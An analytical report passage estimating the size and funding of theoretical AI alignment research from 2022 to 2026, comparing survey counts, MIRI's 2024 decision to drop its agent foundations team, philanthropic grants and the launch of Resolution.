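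The figures are consistent with a wide range of trends. For example, the number of people working on theory could have halved or doubled between 2023 and 2025. The names listed beside the figures are more informative.

### How the team made the reviews

The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, includes any agenda that Leech had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. He used public documents and, where he could, private correspondence. He expected the review to contain more than ten inaccurate claims.

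A year later, for the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the team started from the old list, searched preprints and machine-learning conferences for missing work, collected every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100. They spent about an hour on each entry and used only public information. McAleese was one of its five authors, so any agreement between the review's figures and his counts of organisations is not independent evidence.

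In 2025 Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its review. According to its *Methodology* page, the team gathered more than 3,000 links, including all papers by about 120 safety researchers. A language model filtered the links and sorted them into agendas, and the team then went through them by hand. Ten friends read the draft, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. The finished review has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The team attributes the rise both to growth in the field and to searching harder, so the increase in links can't be used as the field's growth rate.

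An hour or two is enough to find a group's papers but not to learn how its members divide their time, and the team did not publish the calculations behind its FTE figures. Some of the better figures come from the researchers themselves. At Altair's request, the team listed his agent foundations group, Dovetail, at two FTEs averaged over 2024. A member of a group that studies agents with causal models put it at four to eight, depending on how one counts PhD students who work there part of the time. In a comment on the 2023 review, another researcher objected that the team had named the wrong funder for a piece of theoretical work and put it under the wrong agenda.

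A reader from AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment research, pointed out that the 2025 edition gave invented titles for all three papers it listed for the company, though the links led to real work, and that it listed a critique that did not exist. Readers can check titles themselves, but they have no way to check the staff figures.

Two of the team's rules are especially likely to leave out theoretical work. From 2024, the team moved any agenda without public output that year to the end of the list and gave no staff figure for it. The theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on heuristic arguments, had no public output in 2023, so this rule would have excluded it from that year's staff figures. The 2024 review also left out exploratory research that nobody had yet written up as a programme.

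### The theory entries side by side

The table below covers the agendas that Arb Research listed as theory in 2025, with the nearest equivalents from the earlier reviews. Several of the names need explaining:

- The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to define mathematically what an agent is and what it means for two agents to be aligned.
- Natural abstractions is the study of whether different minds arrive at the same concepts.
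- Corrigibility theory uses formal models to work out when an AI would let people correct it or switch it off.
- Research on tiling agents asks whether an agent that rewrites itself would keep its goals.
- Work on high-actuation spaces tries to describe an AI's goals in a way that doesn't depend on the kind of machinery it runs on.

| Agenda | FTEs, 2023 | FTEs, 2024 | 2025, lower bound | 2025, upper bound |
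|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | 2? | 1–10 | 1 | 10 |
| Corrigibility theory | 3 | 1–10 | 1 | 10 |
| Heuristic arguments | no estimate | 1–10 | 1 | 10 |
| Agent foundations | no estimate | 2 (Dovetail only) | no estimate | no estimate |
| Tiling agents | no entry | no entry | 1 | 10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | no entry | no entry | 5 | 10 |
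| High-actuation spaces | no entry | no entry | 1 | 10 |
| Other work on corrigibility | no entry | no entry | 1 | 10 |
| Total of the 2025 figures | – | – | 14 | 73 |

The learning-theoretic agenda is the only one with a single headcount estimate in every year. That estimate rose from two people to three, an increase of 50%.

Agent foundations, the narrow definition of theory, has no usable series. The 2023 review has no entry under that name, and its closest equivalent, on the nature of optimisation, has a question mark in place of an estimate. The 2024 figure covers only Dovetail. In 2025 Arb Research named eight people under agent foundations but gave no headcount estimate.

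After 2023 the team mostly replaced single numbers with size classes such as 1–10. An agenda that shrank from nine people to two would stay in the same class. Six of the eight entries with figures in 2025 are in this class, so the total runs from

3 + 5 + (6 × 1) = 14

to

3 + 10 + (6 × 10) = 73.

If 30 people worked on theory in one year, that number could fall to 15 or rise to 60 the next year without leaving this range. Arb Research puts the growth of the whole field at about 20% a year, or 44% over two years, and a change of that size in the number of people working on theory would not show up in the estimates.

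Choosing a midpoint doesn't help much. The eight ordinary midpoints add up to 43.5, while the geometric midpoints (the square root of the product of the bounds), which arguably suit a class spanning a factor of ten, add up to only 29. Independent errors would narrow the range around 43.5 to roughly 32 to 55, but the errors probably aren't independent. If the team tends to put very small groups in the 1–10 class, for example, most of the entries will be nearer one than ten.

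### Totals that depend on the headings

The choice of entries matters even more than the width of the ranges. Someone who added up everything under "Theory" in each review would conclude that theory had probably shrunk since 2023, because the total goes from about 70 to between 14 and 73.

| What the total includes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the team put under theory that year | 67–71 | 35–196 | 14–73 |
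| The same, without subjects the team had moved elsewhere by 2025 | 28–32 | 14–86 | 14–73 |
| The three agendas with figures in all three years | 7 | 5–23 | 5–23 |

Most of that apparent fall is due to reclassification. In 2023 theory included 22 FTEs at two groups working on cooperation and game theory, 11 at Conjecture, which was trying to build AI that reasons as people do, and six working on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. By 2025 game theory was in a new section on systems of many AIs, and provable safety was in another on building safe systems from scratch. Without these 39 FTEs, the 2023 total is about 30, which is close to the middle of the 2025 range and suggests neither growth nor decline.

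The broad definition of theory should include some of the work that moved to other categories. Adding the 2025 entries for provable safety (10–100 FTEs) and the theory of multiple AIs (10 FTEs) gives a total of 34 to 183 FTEs. Some of that is software and applied work, as in ARIA's programme, so even 183 isn't an upper bound for one consistent kind of research.

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) provides a rough baseline from before ChatGPT. Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on 24 groups and approaches. They estimated that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had 11 research staff, ARC had three and work based on natural abstractions had about two, for a total of 16. They estimated that OpenAI had 30 alignment researchers and DeepMind had 20–25.

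The count of 16 theorists is imprecise. It includes people at ARC, which was also testing whether language models could seek power, and at MIRI, where one project was a dataset for training language models to think out loud. It leaves out about three people Thomas and Eli listed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who studied agents' incentives with causal models. Even allowing for these differences, the number is close to the bottom of the 2025 range and well below the top, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number of theorists grew.

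Comparing the theory totals in the 2023 and 2024 Shallow Reviews also misses what may be the largest single loss, that of MIRI's agent foundations team. The 2023 edition has no theory entry for the team, and the 2024 edition lists it among those known to be inactive, so it adds nothing to either total.

### The same people in several entries

Arb Research lets a person appear under more than one agenda. Its 2025 survey lists Abram Demski under agent foundations and tiling agents, Sam Eisenstat under agent foundations and natural abstractions, and John Wentworth and David Lorell under natural abstractions and corrigibility theory. The team doesn't explain how it divides a person's time between agendas, so adding up the entries may count some people twice.

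The nine theory entries for 2025 contain 45 names belonging to 41 different people, so double counting within theory is probably around 10%, which is small compared with a fivefold range. The 41 is not a headcount, because the lists give only "some names" and not everyone on them works on theory full-time. Still, it suggests that the true figure for these agendas is in the tens, and not close to the bottom of the range unless many of those named are part-time.

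Double counting is probably worse in other parts of the field. In the section on evaluations, the lower bounds alone add up to 361 FTEs, or 60% of the 604 people in McAleese's count of the entire technical field. Arb Research may have included academics whom McAleese missed, but METR and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind each appear under three of the evaluation agendas. Dividing theory's total by the sum of all the entries would therefore understate its share. Dividing by McAleese's 604 instead gives a share between 2% and 12%, although the two counts cover somewhat different people.

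### Where named researchers went

The names in the reviews also let readers follow individual careers, and some theorists left for other work. Thomas Kwa is listed under the theory of optimisation in 2023 and under tests of language models' abilities in 2025. Paul Christiano is listed under ARC's theory work in 2023 and at the US government's safety institute in 2024.

The survey team listed shard theory, which models an agent as a collection of competing motivations, under theory in 2023, with four FTEs. In 2024 they described it as mostly empirical machine learning, and in 2025 they gave it no entry. Alex Turner, one of its founders, appears in the 2025 survey under Google DeepMind and under methods for steering and training language models.

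Jacob Pfau moved in the other direction. He is listed in 2023 with a group that mostly ran experiments on language models, and in 2025 under asymptotic guarantees, where most of the names are from the UK's AI Security Institute. That agenda had no entry before 2025, and its headcount estimate has the highest lower bound of any theory entry with a range. These cases show that people moved in both directions, but there are too few of them to tell which was more common.

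The disappearance of an entry is weaker evidence. Six theory entries from 2023, including shard theory, were gone by 2025. They had totalled 13 FTEs, but some of those people were still doing related work under another heading. Chris Lakin, for example, had his own entry in 2023 for formalising the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and in 2025 the team listed one of his essays in the section on systems of many AIs. Agendas in this field also rarely last long. Leech wrote in 2023 that the active ones had changed completely in five years.

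### Announced funding

Of the three reviews, only the 2024 one consistently includes a line for publicly announced funding, which covers 2023 and 2024 together. Its theory entries include question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), a scheme in which an AI would work out its own goal from a fully mathematical definition.

| Entry in the 2024 review | Announced funding, 2023–24 | FTEs in 2024 |
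|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $10.3 million | 25 |
| Center for AI Safety | $9.8 million | 10–50 |
| Provably safe AI | over $10 million | 10–50 |
| ARC's theory work | $1.7 million | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | $123,000 | 3 |
| Dovetail | $60,000 | 2 |
| QACI | $55,000 | 1–10 |

The last four rows total about $1.9 million, just under a tenth of what FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety received together. ARC accounts for 88% of that $1.9 million. This fits Todd's account of how hard it was for agent foundations to get money from the largest funder. The gap is weaker evidence about theory in the broad sense, because the entry for provably safe AI, which the team had by then filed outside theory, is about as large as the entry for either of the two organisations.

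Theorists' lower computing costs can't fully explain the gap. FAR.AI had about 10 FTEs in 2023 and 25 in 2024, which works out at $293,000 per FTE per year. The same calculation gives about $25,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda and, on its 2024 staff alone, $30,000 for Dovetail. Those amounts would hardly cover a researcher's salary, even with no computing costs. The theorists must have had other income, or the list must be missing some of their grants.

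At least some money seems to be missing. The 2023 review listed more than $438,000 in resources for QACI, eight times the later figure. It also reported a single-year income of £3.4 million for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on conflict and cooperation between AI systems, but the center's announced funding for 2023–24 was only $1.3 million. Kosoy also received money from ARIA for work on provable safety, which an analyst could reasonably count under either heading. Eight of the 14 theory entries, including natural abstractions and corrigibility theory, have no amount listed.

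The comparison also sets FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, which are whole organisations, against theory entries that are mostly single projects. The Center for AI Safety does advocacy and field-building as well as research. It would be fairer to compare ARC with one language-model agenda of similar size, such as Redwood Research's work on control. That work had nine FTEs and $6.4 million, nearly four times ARC's $1.7 million, but ARC's headcount is given only as a range of 1–10 FTEs, so the difference in funding per person is unknown.

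These figures do not establish a trend, because the 2023 review mixed organisations' incomes with individual grants and guesses, and Arb Research stopped collecting funding figures in 2025.

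## What happened to the organisations that did theoretical work

The number of people at organisations devoted to agent foundations fell by about half between 2022 and 2025, according to McAleese's figures. The whole fall was due to a decision by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by far the largest of these organisations, to part with its agent foundations team in June 2024, although it had enough money to keep the team. The smaller groups mostly survived, some on very little money. Resolution opened in 2026 with far more money than any of them had ever had, but it works mainly on other kinds of theory.

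### Why MIRI gave up agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He soon concluded that a more intelligent AI would not automatically be more moral, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. According to a MIRI strategy update (2024), agent foundations became its focus only in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI worked mainly on a more engineering-heavy research programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". Agent foundations had therefore stopped being MIRI's main project about five years before ChatGPT was released.

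MIRI reported at the end of 2024 that its yearly spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged between a low of $5.4 million in 2022 and a high of $7.7 million in 2020. It began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020. Over the next two years it looked for a new plan and supported agent foundations on a smaller scale.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. It still considered an international agreement to halt AI development unlikely, but thought every other plan even less likely to work. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's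 greater strength in the longer term and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators.

In the January update, MIRI also promised to continue its alignment research and expand the research team. Three months later, the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority. In June, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but they now doubted that its kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separate project with its own funding, but decided against both.

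Lack of money did not force MIRI's move from alignment research to policy work. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and had not held a fundraiser since 2019. If anything, the move put its income at risk, because MIRI didn't know whether donors who had funded its research would also fund policy work.

MIRI did not shrink after the team left. It projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and about $7.1 million for 2025, and planned for about $8 million in 2026. Counting its whole budget as theory funding would show growth of more than 40% in the two years after it dropped the team. MIRI kept some alignment research, which a member of its communications staff described as "much less than before" in reply to a question from Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum.

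MIRI's announcements don't give the size of its agent foundations team or the team's share of spending. McAleese's table lists ten technical FTEs at MIRI, and Thomas and Eli counted 11 research staff there in 2022, some of them on other projects, so the team probably had no more than ten people. At Forethought's rate of about $320,000 per FTE, ten people would have cost $3.2 million, or 59% of MIRI's spending in 2022. A team of four would have cost $1.3 million, or 24%.

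Language models influenced MIRI's decision by making its leaders think that less time remained and by making the public more willing to listen, not by competing for its staff or donors. If GPT-4 had arrived ten years later, Soares and Yudkowsky might have kept the team. In that case, the boom reduced theoretical work, even though nobody moved money from theory to language-model research.

### What the team's members did next

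The researchers lost their funding, whatever MIRI's reasons were. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured money. He set up a Patreon page so that readers could support him with small regular donations. The discussions that led to the team's departure, and then grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year, a loss that a yearly headcount would not show.

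Several people inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to continue roughly what he had been doing, and he stayed with tiling agents rather than switching to language models. He describes this research as the study of when one intelligence can trust another. An AI that can rewrite itself will avoid harmful changes only if it has good reason to trust the version it is about to create, and people face a similar problem in deciding whether to trust the AI.

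He also expected to publish more. MIRI had done much of its research in secret, and he thought this slowed the work because outsiders could not respond to it. Surveys such as Arb Research's depend on public output, so a theorist who loses his salary by leaving a secretive employer can become easier to count.

Demski's finances seem to have recovered. FutureSearch, which publishes machine-written forecasts about charities, reported in 2026 that he had funding through the end of the year, another $100,000 arranged through Manifund, and about $2,000 a month from Patreon. FutureSearch is a weak source, but the figures fit with his continued work on agent foundations.

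The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations of $165,000 to AFFINE for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. The combined $244,000 would not pay for one person for a year at Forethought's rate.

Other people in agent foundations did better in that round. The table compares that round with the previous one, using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Sam Eisenstat is another former member of MIRI's research staff. CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, works on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda.

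| Recipient | Recommended in 2024 | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | – | $258,000 |
| AFFINE, both grants | – | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | – | $230,000 |
| CORAL | – | $140,000 |
| Total | $103,000 | $1,465,000 |
| Share of the round | 0.5% | 4.3% |

The amount rose fourteenfold in the year after MIRI dropped its team. The true increase was probably smaller, because this round supplied less than half of SFF's giving in 2024 and some of these people may have had other grants that year. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to all causes fell by roughly $4 million in 2025, but only some of that money had gone to agent foundations. SFF's extra $1.4 million could have offset theorists' losses from that fund, so total philanthropic funding for agent foundations may not have fallen in 2025.

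Funding for theoretical work remained precarious, however. SFF recommended slightly more for MIRI in 2025 ($1.6 million, mostly conditional on matching donations) than for all five recipients in the table combined. A theorist who relies on one funder can also lose a grant for reasons unrelated to research, as Wentworth did in 2026.

AFFINE has since turned to training. Its *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* ran near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026, with Demski among the mentors. *AFFINE: a retrospective* reports that thirty people took part and that the organisers plan another seminar and a fellowship for longer projects. A month of thirty people's time is 2.5 FTE-years, so the seminar will barely affect the number of theorists unless some participants find paid work in the field.

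The organisers blame funding and status for pushing newcomers towards problems that yield quick results, much as Wentworth does in his story of Alice and Bob. The habit seemed hard to break even at their own seminar. They told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but found that people didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. According to one participant, the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through the month and told everyone to stop concentrating on presentable results.

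### The other groups

Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, two months before MIRI's team left. By the institute's own account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy barred it from raising money or hiring starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Because of the fundraising ban, donors could not have saved it. The closure had little effect on agent foundations, because the institute covered many subjects and Thomas and Eli counted only about three theorists there in 2022.

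ARC continued its theoretical work but lost people to work on existing models. Its team for testing language models became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023. In 2024, the US government appointed ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, as head of AI safety at its new institute. McAleese's 2025 table lists four FTEs at ARC and 31 at METR, so theory accounts for about 11% of their combined staff. Most of METR's staff joined to evaluate models and would probably not have worked on ARC's mathematics. SFF recommended $197,000 for ARC in 2024, and Resolution described ARC as scaling up in 2026.

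CORAL has stayed small, possibly in part because money was short. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit that has supported Kosoy's research, reported in mid-2024 that its core work was not fully funded for that year and that it was applying for more money, partly for her research. The $140,000 that SFF recommended for CORAL in 2025 is less than half the cost of one FTE at Forethought's rate. The research has continued, though, with Arb Research's estimate for the agenda rising from two people to three over this period, and Kosoy has also received money from ARIA.

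Dovetail, Alex Altair's group, is harder to track. McAleese gives it five FTEs in 2025, whereas Altair reported an average of two for 2024. It may have grown, or McAleese may have counted part-time members as full-time staff. Neither of the two SFF rounds lists a grant to it.

Orthogonal, which develops the QACI scheme for giving an AI a mathematically defined goal, looks most like a group that ran short of money. SFF gave it $55,000 in July 2023, according to the grant database page *General support of Algorithm Design* (Longterm Wiki), but it does not appear in either later round. These records don't show whether funders turned it down or it stopped applying. It had not disappeared by July 2026, when allai.events' *Research Talks* (2026) advertised a lecture in Finland by a researcher who worked with Orthogonal and helped to organise the AFFINE seminar.

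Theorists could raise much more if they worked on neural networks, as Timaeus did. The group uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a network learns to the geometry of the parameter settings that fit its training data. According to *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Timaeus launched in October 2023 and raised about $600,000 that year, including $455,000 from SFF. It received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and merged into Resolution in June 2026.

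In a single year, Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus more than twice what SFF recommended for all five agent foundations recipients. Todd had written that most agent foundations work fell below Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. Timaeus does theoretical work in the broad sense, so the funder was evidently not opposed to mathematics, though it may have wanted results that researchers could check on existing models.

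### Checking the fall from 17 to 8

McAleese's corrected 2025 table puts four organisations under agent foundations. The figures for 2022 follow his constant-size rule.

| Organisation | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10 | 0 |
| Dovetail | 5 | 5 |
| CORAL | 2 | 2 |
| Orthogonal | not yet founded | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |
| Share of the technical field | 4.4% of 386 | 1.3% of 604 |
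| Total with ARC's four FTEs added | 21 | 12 |
| Share with ARC added | 5.4% | 2.0% |

Agent foundations' share in 2025 is 0.30 times its share in 2022, while the field grew by a factor of 1.56. Multiplying the two gives the change in the number of people:

0.30 × 1.56 ≈ 0.47.

The table therefore shows an absolute loss of 53% as well as a relative one. With ARC included, the absolute loss is 43%.

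Without MIRI, the theory count rises from seven to eight, so there is no absolute loss. Theory's share of the field still falls from 1.9% to 1.3% when MIRI is left out of both the theory count and the field's total, because the rest of the field grew faster than these small groups.

MIRI's entry probably exaggerates the fall. It counts all ten FTEs as agent foundations researchers in 2022, although some did other work. It then drops to zero because McAleese lists MIRI's technical work as closing in 2024, even though MIRI kept some alignment research. The table also omits former staff who carried on alone. Wentworth and Lorell are missing too, so the total would be too low even if all of MIRI's researchers had stopped doing research.

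Suppose that MIRI had *m* people working on agent foundations in 2022, and that *r* of them were still doing so independently in 2025. The corrected totals are then

7 + *m* in 2022 and 8 + *r* in 2025,

so the number of people fell only if *m* was greater than *r* + 1. Demski and Eisenstat continued, and MIRI announced that Garrabrant would as well. If all three were working full-time in 2025, the number fell only if MIRI's team had more than four people in 2022.

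| Assumption | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's table as it stands | 17 | 8 | 53% fewer |
| Ten at MIRI, of whom three continued | 17 | 11 | 35% fewer |
| Five at MIRI, of whom three continued | 12 | 11 | 8% fewer |
| Four at MIRI, of whom three continued | 11 | 11 | none |

Dovetail's entry could also change the result. If Dovetail had one person in 2022 instead of five, every figure for that year would be four lower, and the last two rows would show growth. The evidence supports a fall of at most half, but a modest fall or no change fits it about as well.

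Under the broad definition, the count depends on Timaeus, with eight FTEs, and Simplex, with two, both of which McAleese lists under interpretability. Simplex applies ideas from the mathematics of prediction to what happens inside neural networks. Neither group existed in 2022. Adding them to ARC and the agent foundations groups gives 21 people in 2022 and 22 in 2025. Including the three people at the Future of Humanity Institute raises the 2022 figure to 24. Some of the work at Timaeus and Simplex is experimental, so the number of theorists under this definition may have fallen a little by 2025, but there is no sign of a collapse.

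### Resolution and its $160 million

Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, who had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. The other three came from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose alignment team had run the Alignment Project. They include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, who leads Resolution's research. The founders argue that no large alignment organisation was devoted to theory, and that small groups could not afford the engineering and computing needed to automate it.

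Resolution says it had hoped to raise $100–150 million initially, and that Coefficient Giving offered $160 million within six weeks of their first conversation. The announcement doesn't say how long the grant lasts, so any yearly figure requires an assumption. The table below spreads the $108 million base and the full grant evenly over different periods and compares the yearly amounts with MIRI's spending in 2020, its highest before ChatGPT. MIRI spent $7.7 million that year, or about $9.6 million if prices have since risen by a quarter.

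| Assumed duration | Base grant per year | Multiple of MIRI's peak | Full grant per year | Multiple of MIRI's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $54 million | 5.6 | $80 million | 8.3 |
| 3 years | $36 million | 3.7 | $53 million | 5.5 |
| 4 years | $27 million | 2.8 | $40 million | 4.2 |
| 5 years | $22 million | 2.2 | $32 million | 3.3 |

Even the smallest figure is more than double MIRI's peak budget. That budget also covered administration and other projects, so the gap with MIRI's spending on agent foundations is even larger.

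However, much of Resolution's money will pay for things other than theorists. It is also hiring experimental researchers, engineers and operations staff, and it wants computing power for AI systems that reason about mathematics and for small and medium-sized experiments. Its founders expect automation to produce many wrong results that look right, and they hope to filter these out by checking theory and experiment against each other. Resolution has not announced how its spending divides between theory and experiment, and even it might find the split hard to work out because the two are meant to work together.

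Its target of 40–80 FTEs allows a rough estimate of how much it could spend on computing. Sixty people for four years would be 240 FTE-years, so the base grant would provide $450,000 per FTE-year. At Forethought's rate, $320,000 of that would cover an ordinary nonprofit's costs, leaving about $31 million in total for higher pay and computing. A shorter grant or a smaller staff would leave more. Even if only a third of the base grant went to theory, that would be $9 million a year, close to MIRI's peak annual budget.

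### How many of Resolution's theorists are new

None of Resolution's seven founders is new to alignment, so its opening did not change the number of theorists. McAleese's table already lists eight FTEs at Timaeus and 50 at the UK institute. Adding Resolution to the table without removing those who moved from these organisations would count them twice.

Researchers who change organisations can still end up spending more time on theory. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left Google DeepMind for the UK institute, he thought of it as setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. At Resolution he can concentrate on alignment, which adds to the FTEs working on theory but not to the field's headcount. The British government has to replace the experienced staff it loses or do less alignment research itself.

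Future hires could come from outside the field, as Murfet once did from mathematics. But Resolution mainly wants experienced researchers and does not plan to train people who need a lot of supervision. It concedes that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers. As a hypothetical example, Resolution could reach 60 staff by taking 15 from its two parent groups, 10 from other theory groups and 35 from elsewhere. If 15 of those 35 were engineers and operations staff, theoretical work would gain 20 people, a third of Resolution's headcount.

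### How much will go to agent foundations

Agent foundations in the narrow sense is a small part of Resolution's plans. Its founders list five areas of interest, including game theory, which has agent foundations as one of its three topics. If the five areas shared $27 million a year equally, and the three topics shared game theory's part equally, agent foundations would get $1.8 million a year, slightly more than SFF recommended for it in 2025.

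Resolution may spend much less than that, because it intends to begin with only some of the five areas, depending on which research directors it can recruit. Its founders also expect some ideas from agent foundations could improve methods for today's language models. A theorist hired for that purpose might work on applications instead of the nature of agents, and someone surveying the field could reasonably classify her as either a theoretical or an applied researcher.

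Independent theorists might benefit more from Resolution's small regranting budget. Resolution has also promised to recommend smaller organisations to funders. Even 1% of the base grant would be $1.08 million, more than four times what SFF recommended for AFFINE in 2025.

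## How far the counts agree, and how much error they carry

Other people have given figures for four of the organisations on McAleese's 2025 lists, and these are probably better informed than his. Three are higher and one is much lower.

| Organisation | McAleese's FTEs, September 2025 | Other figure | Who gave it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | 18 | A member, 2025 |
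| Google DeepMind | 30 | 30–50 | The safety team, August 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | more than 40 | A reader of the list, 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | 50 | more than 100 | The institute, by June 2026 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 | about 6 | A staff member, 2025 |

Both figures for the Center for Human-Compatible AI describe the same period, so the gap between them is an error. The member's figure already excludes people on the centre's website who don't work on safety. McAleese listed 25 people there in 2022, so if the member is right, the centre shrank by 28% rather than 60%.

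*AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind*, an August 2024 summary by DeepMind's safety team, reports that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. When a reader asked how big the team was, a co-author replied that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excluded people working on present-day safety and on resistance to attacks. McAleese's figure of 30 for the following year is therefore at the bottom of a range that was already a year old.

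The same growth rates give an estimate for 2022. The team grew by a factor of

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90,

so if it had 30–50 people in August 2024, it had about 16–26 at the end of 2022. McAleese's estimate that year was 20, in the middle of this range. He seems to have counted nearly the whole team in 2022 but at most three quarters of it in 2025.

The gap for the UK AI Security Institute is harder to interpret, because the two figures are nine months apart and hiring could explain some of the difference. But to explain all of it, the institute would have had to double its technical staff while the government planned to hold its funding roughly level. The institute's budget also suggests that McAleese's figure was low. He lists 75 people there, including 25 in governance, which would mean a budget of about $1.1 million per person. This is only a rough check, because the budget also covers operations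 staff, computing and grants. Most of the gap is probably due to error or to a narrower definition of safety work.

The disagreement about the Leverhulme Centre is over how much of its work is relevant. The staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of it concerned the governance of highly advanced AI, and expected the same of other broad institutions, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the staff at those two and at the AI Now Institute would reduce the non-technical total of 489 by 41.

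Across the three technical organisations, McAleese counted 90 people where the other figures give at least 158, so his coverage was at most 57%. If his coverage was the same across the whole technical table, the field had about 1,060 people in 2025 instead of 604. However, people are more likely to write in when a list undercounts their organisation than when it is right, so 57% is probably too low for the whole table. Correcting only these three rows raises the total to 672.

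### What errors do to the growth rate

A count can be badly wrong about the size of a field and still be right about its growth. Let N be the true number of people in a year and c the coverage, so that the count is c × N. Dividing a later year (2) by an earlier one (1) gives

measured growth = (N2/N1) × (c2/c1).

If a list includes 60% of the field in both years, the coverage terms cancel and the measured growth is correct. If coverage fell from 80% to 50%, a measured doubling hides much faster growth:

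N2/N1 = 2 × (80/50) = 3.2.

The table applies the formula to a count that doubles in three years, as McAleese's technical count did.

| Coverage in 2022 | Coverage in 2025 | True growth | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 2.0 times | 26% |
| 80% | 60% | 2.7 times | 39% |
| 80% | 50% | 3.2 times | 47% |
| 50% | 80% | 1.25 times | 8% |

The same formula works for overcounts, where coverage is above 100%. McAleese listed four people at the Leverhulme Centre in 2022 and 25 in 2025, a sixfold increase. If the correct counts were four and six, the centre grew by only half.

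### Which way coverage moved

Coverage of technical research probably fell, most clearly at DeepMind and possibly at other companies too. McAleese's method misses more safety work as that work spreads beyond full-time safety teams.

Another gap is that McAleese counted students and trainees in 2022 but mostly left them out in 2025. AI safety research fellowships are expected to produce 2,000–2,500 fellows in 2026. If each did two months of full-time research (an invented average), that would add about 375 FTEs, more than half of McAleese's technical total for 2025.

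The counts also omit much of the work at universities and in China. Researchers from 466 institutions applied to the UK's Alignment Project, which shows how widely academic interest has spread, although many of the applicants may not have been working on alignment yet. McAleese's table has no row for Z.ai or for a Beijing group that describes its work as AI safety.

On the other hand, McAleese searched more thoroughly the second time. If the 20 groups without a row in his 2022 list already had their current combined staff of 143 FTEs that year, his estimate of 300 covered about 68% of the people at groups known today. If they had half that many, it covered about 81%.

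For 2025, 80,000 Hours' figure of roughly 1,000 people in alignment and control implies coverage of about 60%. On these assumptions, the technical field grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, or 31–39% a year. This probably overstates growth somewhat, because the 2022 calculation leaves out groups that McAleese missed both times, while the figure of 1,000 may include them. Coverage of technical research probably fell, but by less than the drop from 80% to 50% in the example.

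Non-technical coverage, by contrast, seems to have widened. McAleese's 2025 table includes four Chinese governance organisations, with 35 FTEs in total. None was on his 2022 list, although two already existed. He also raised his figure for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, from 10 to 20, although a reader had told him in 2022 that well under ten of its researchers focused on safety. His totals therefore probably understate technical growth and overstate non-technical growth.

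### Comparing the money with the people

Funding provides a check on the headcount that doesn't depend on staff pages. The 2025 grants in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $566 million. Dividing that by McAleese's 1,100 people gives just over $500,000 per person, not counting money from companies or governments.

Philanthropists don't pay everyone on his lists, however. Leaving out the 246 FTEs he counts at four large AI companies and at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union raises the figure to about $660,000 per person, roughly twice Forethought's cost of about $320,000 per FTE. At Forethought's rate, the money would pay for about 1,770 people, but the lists have about 855 outside those companies and government bodies.

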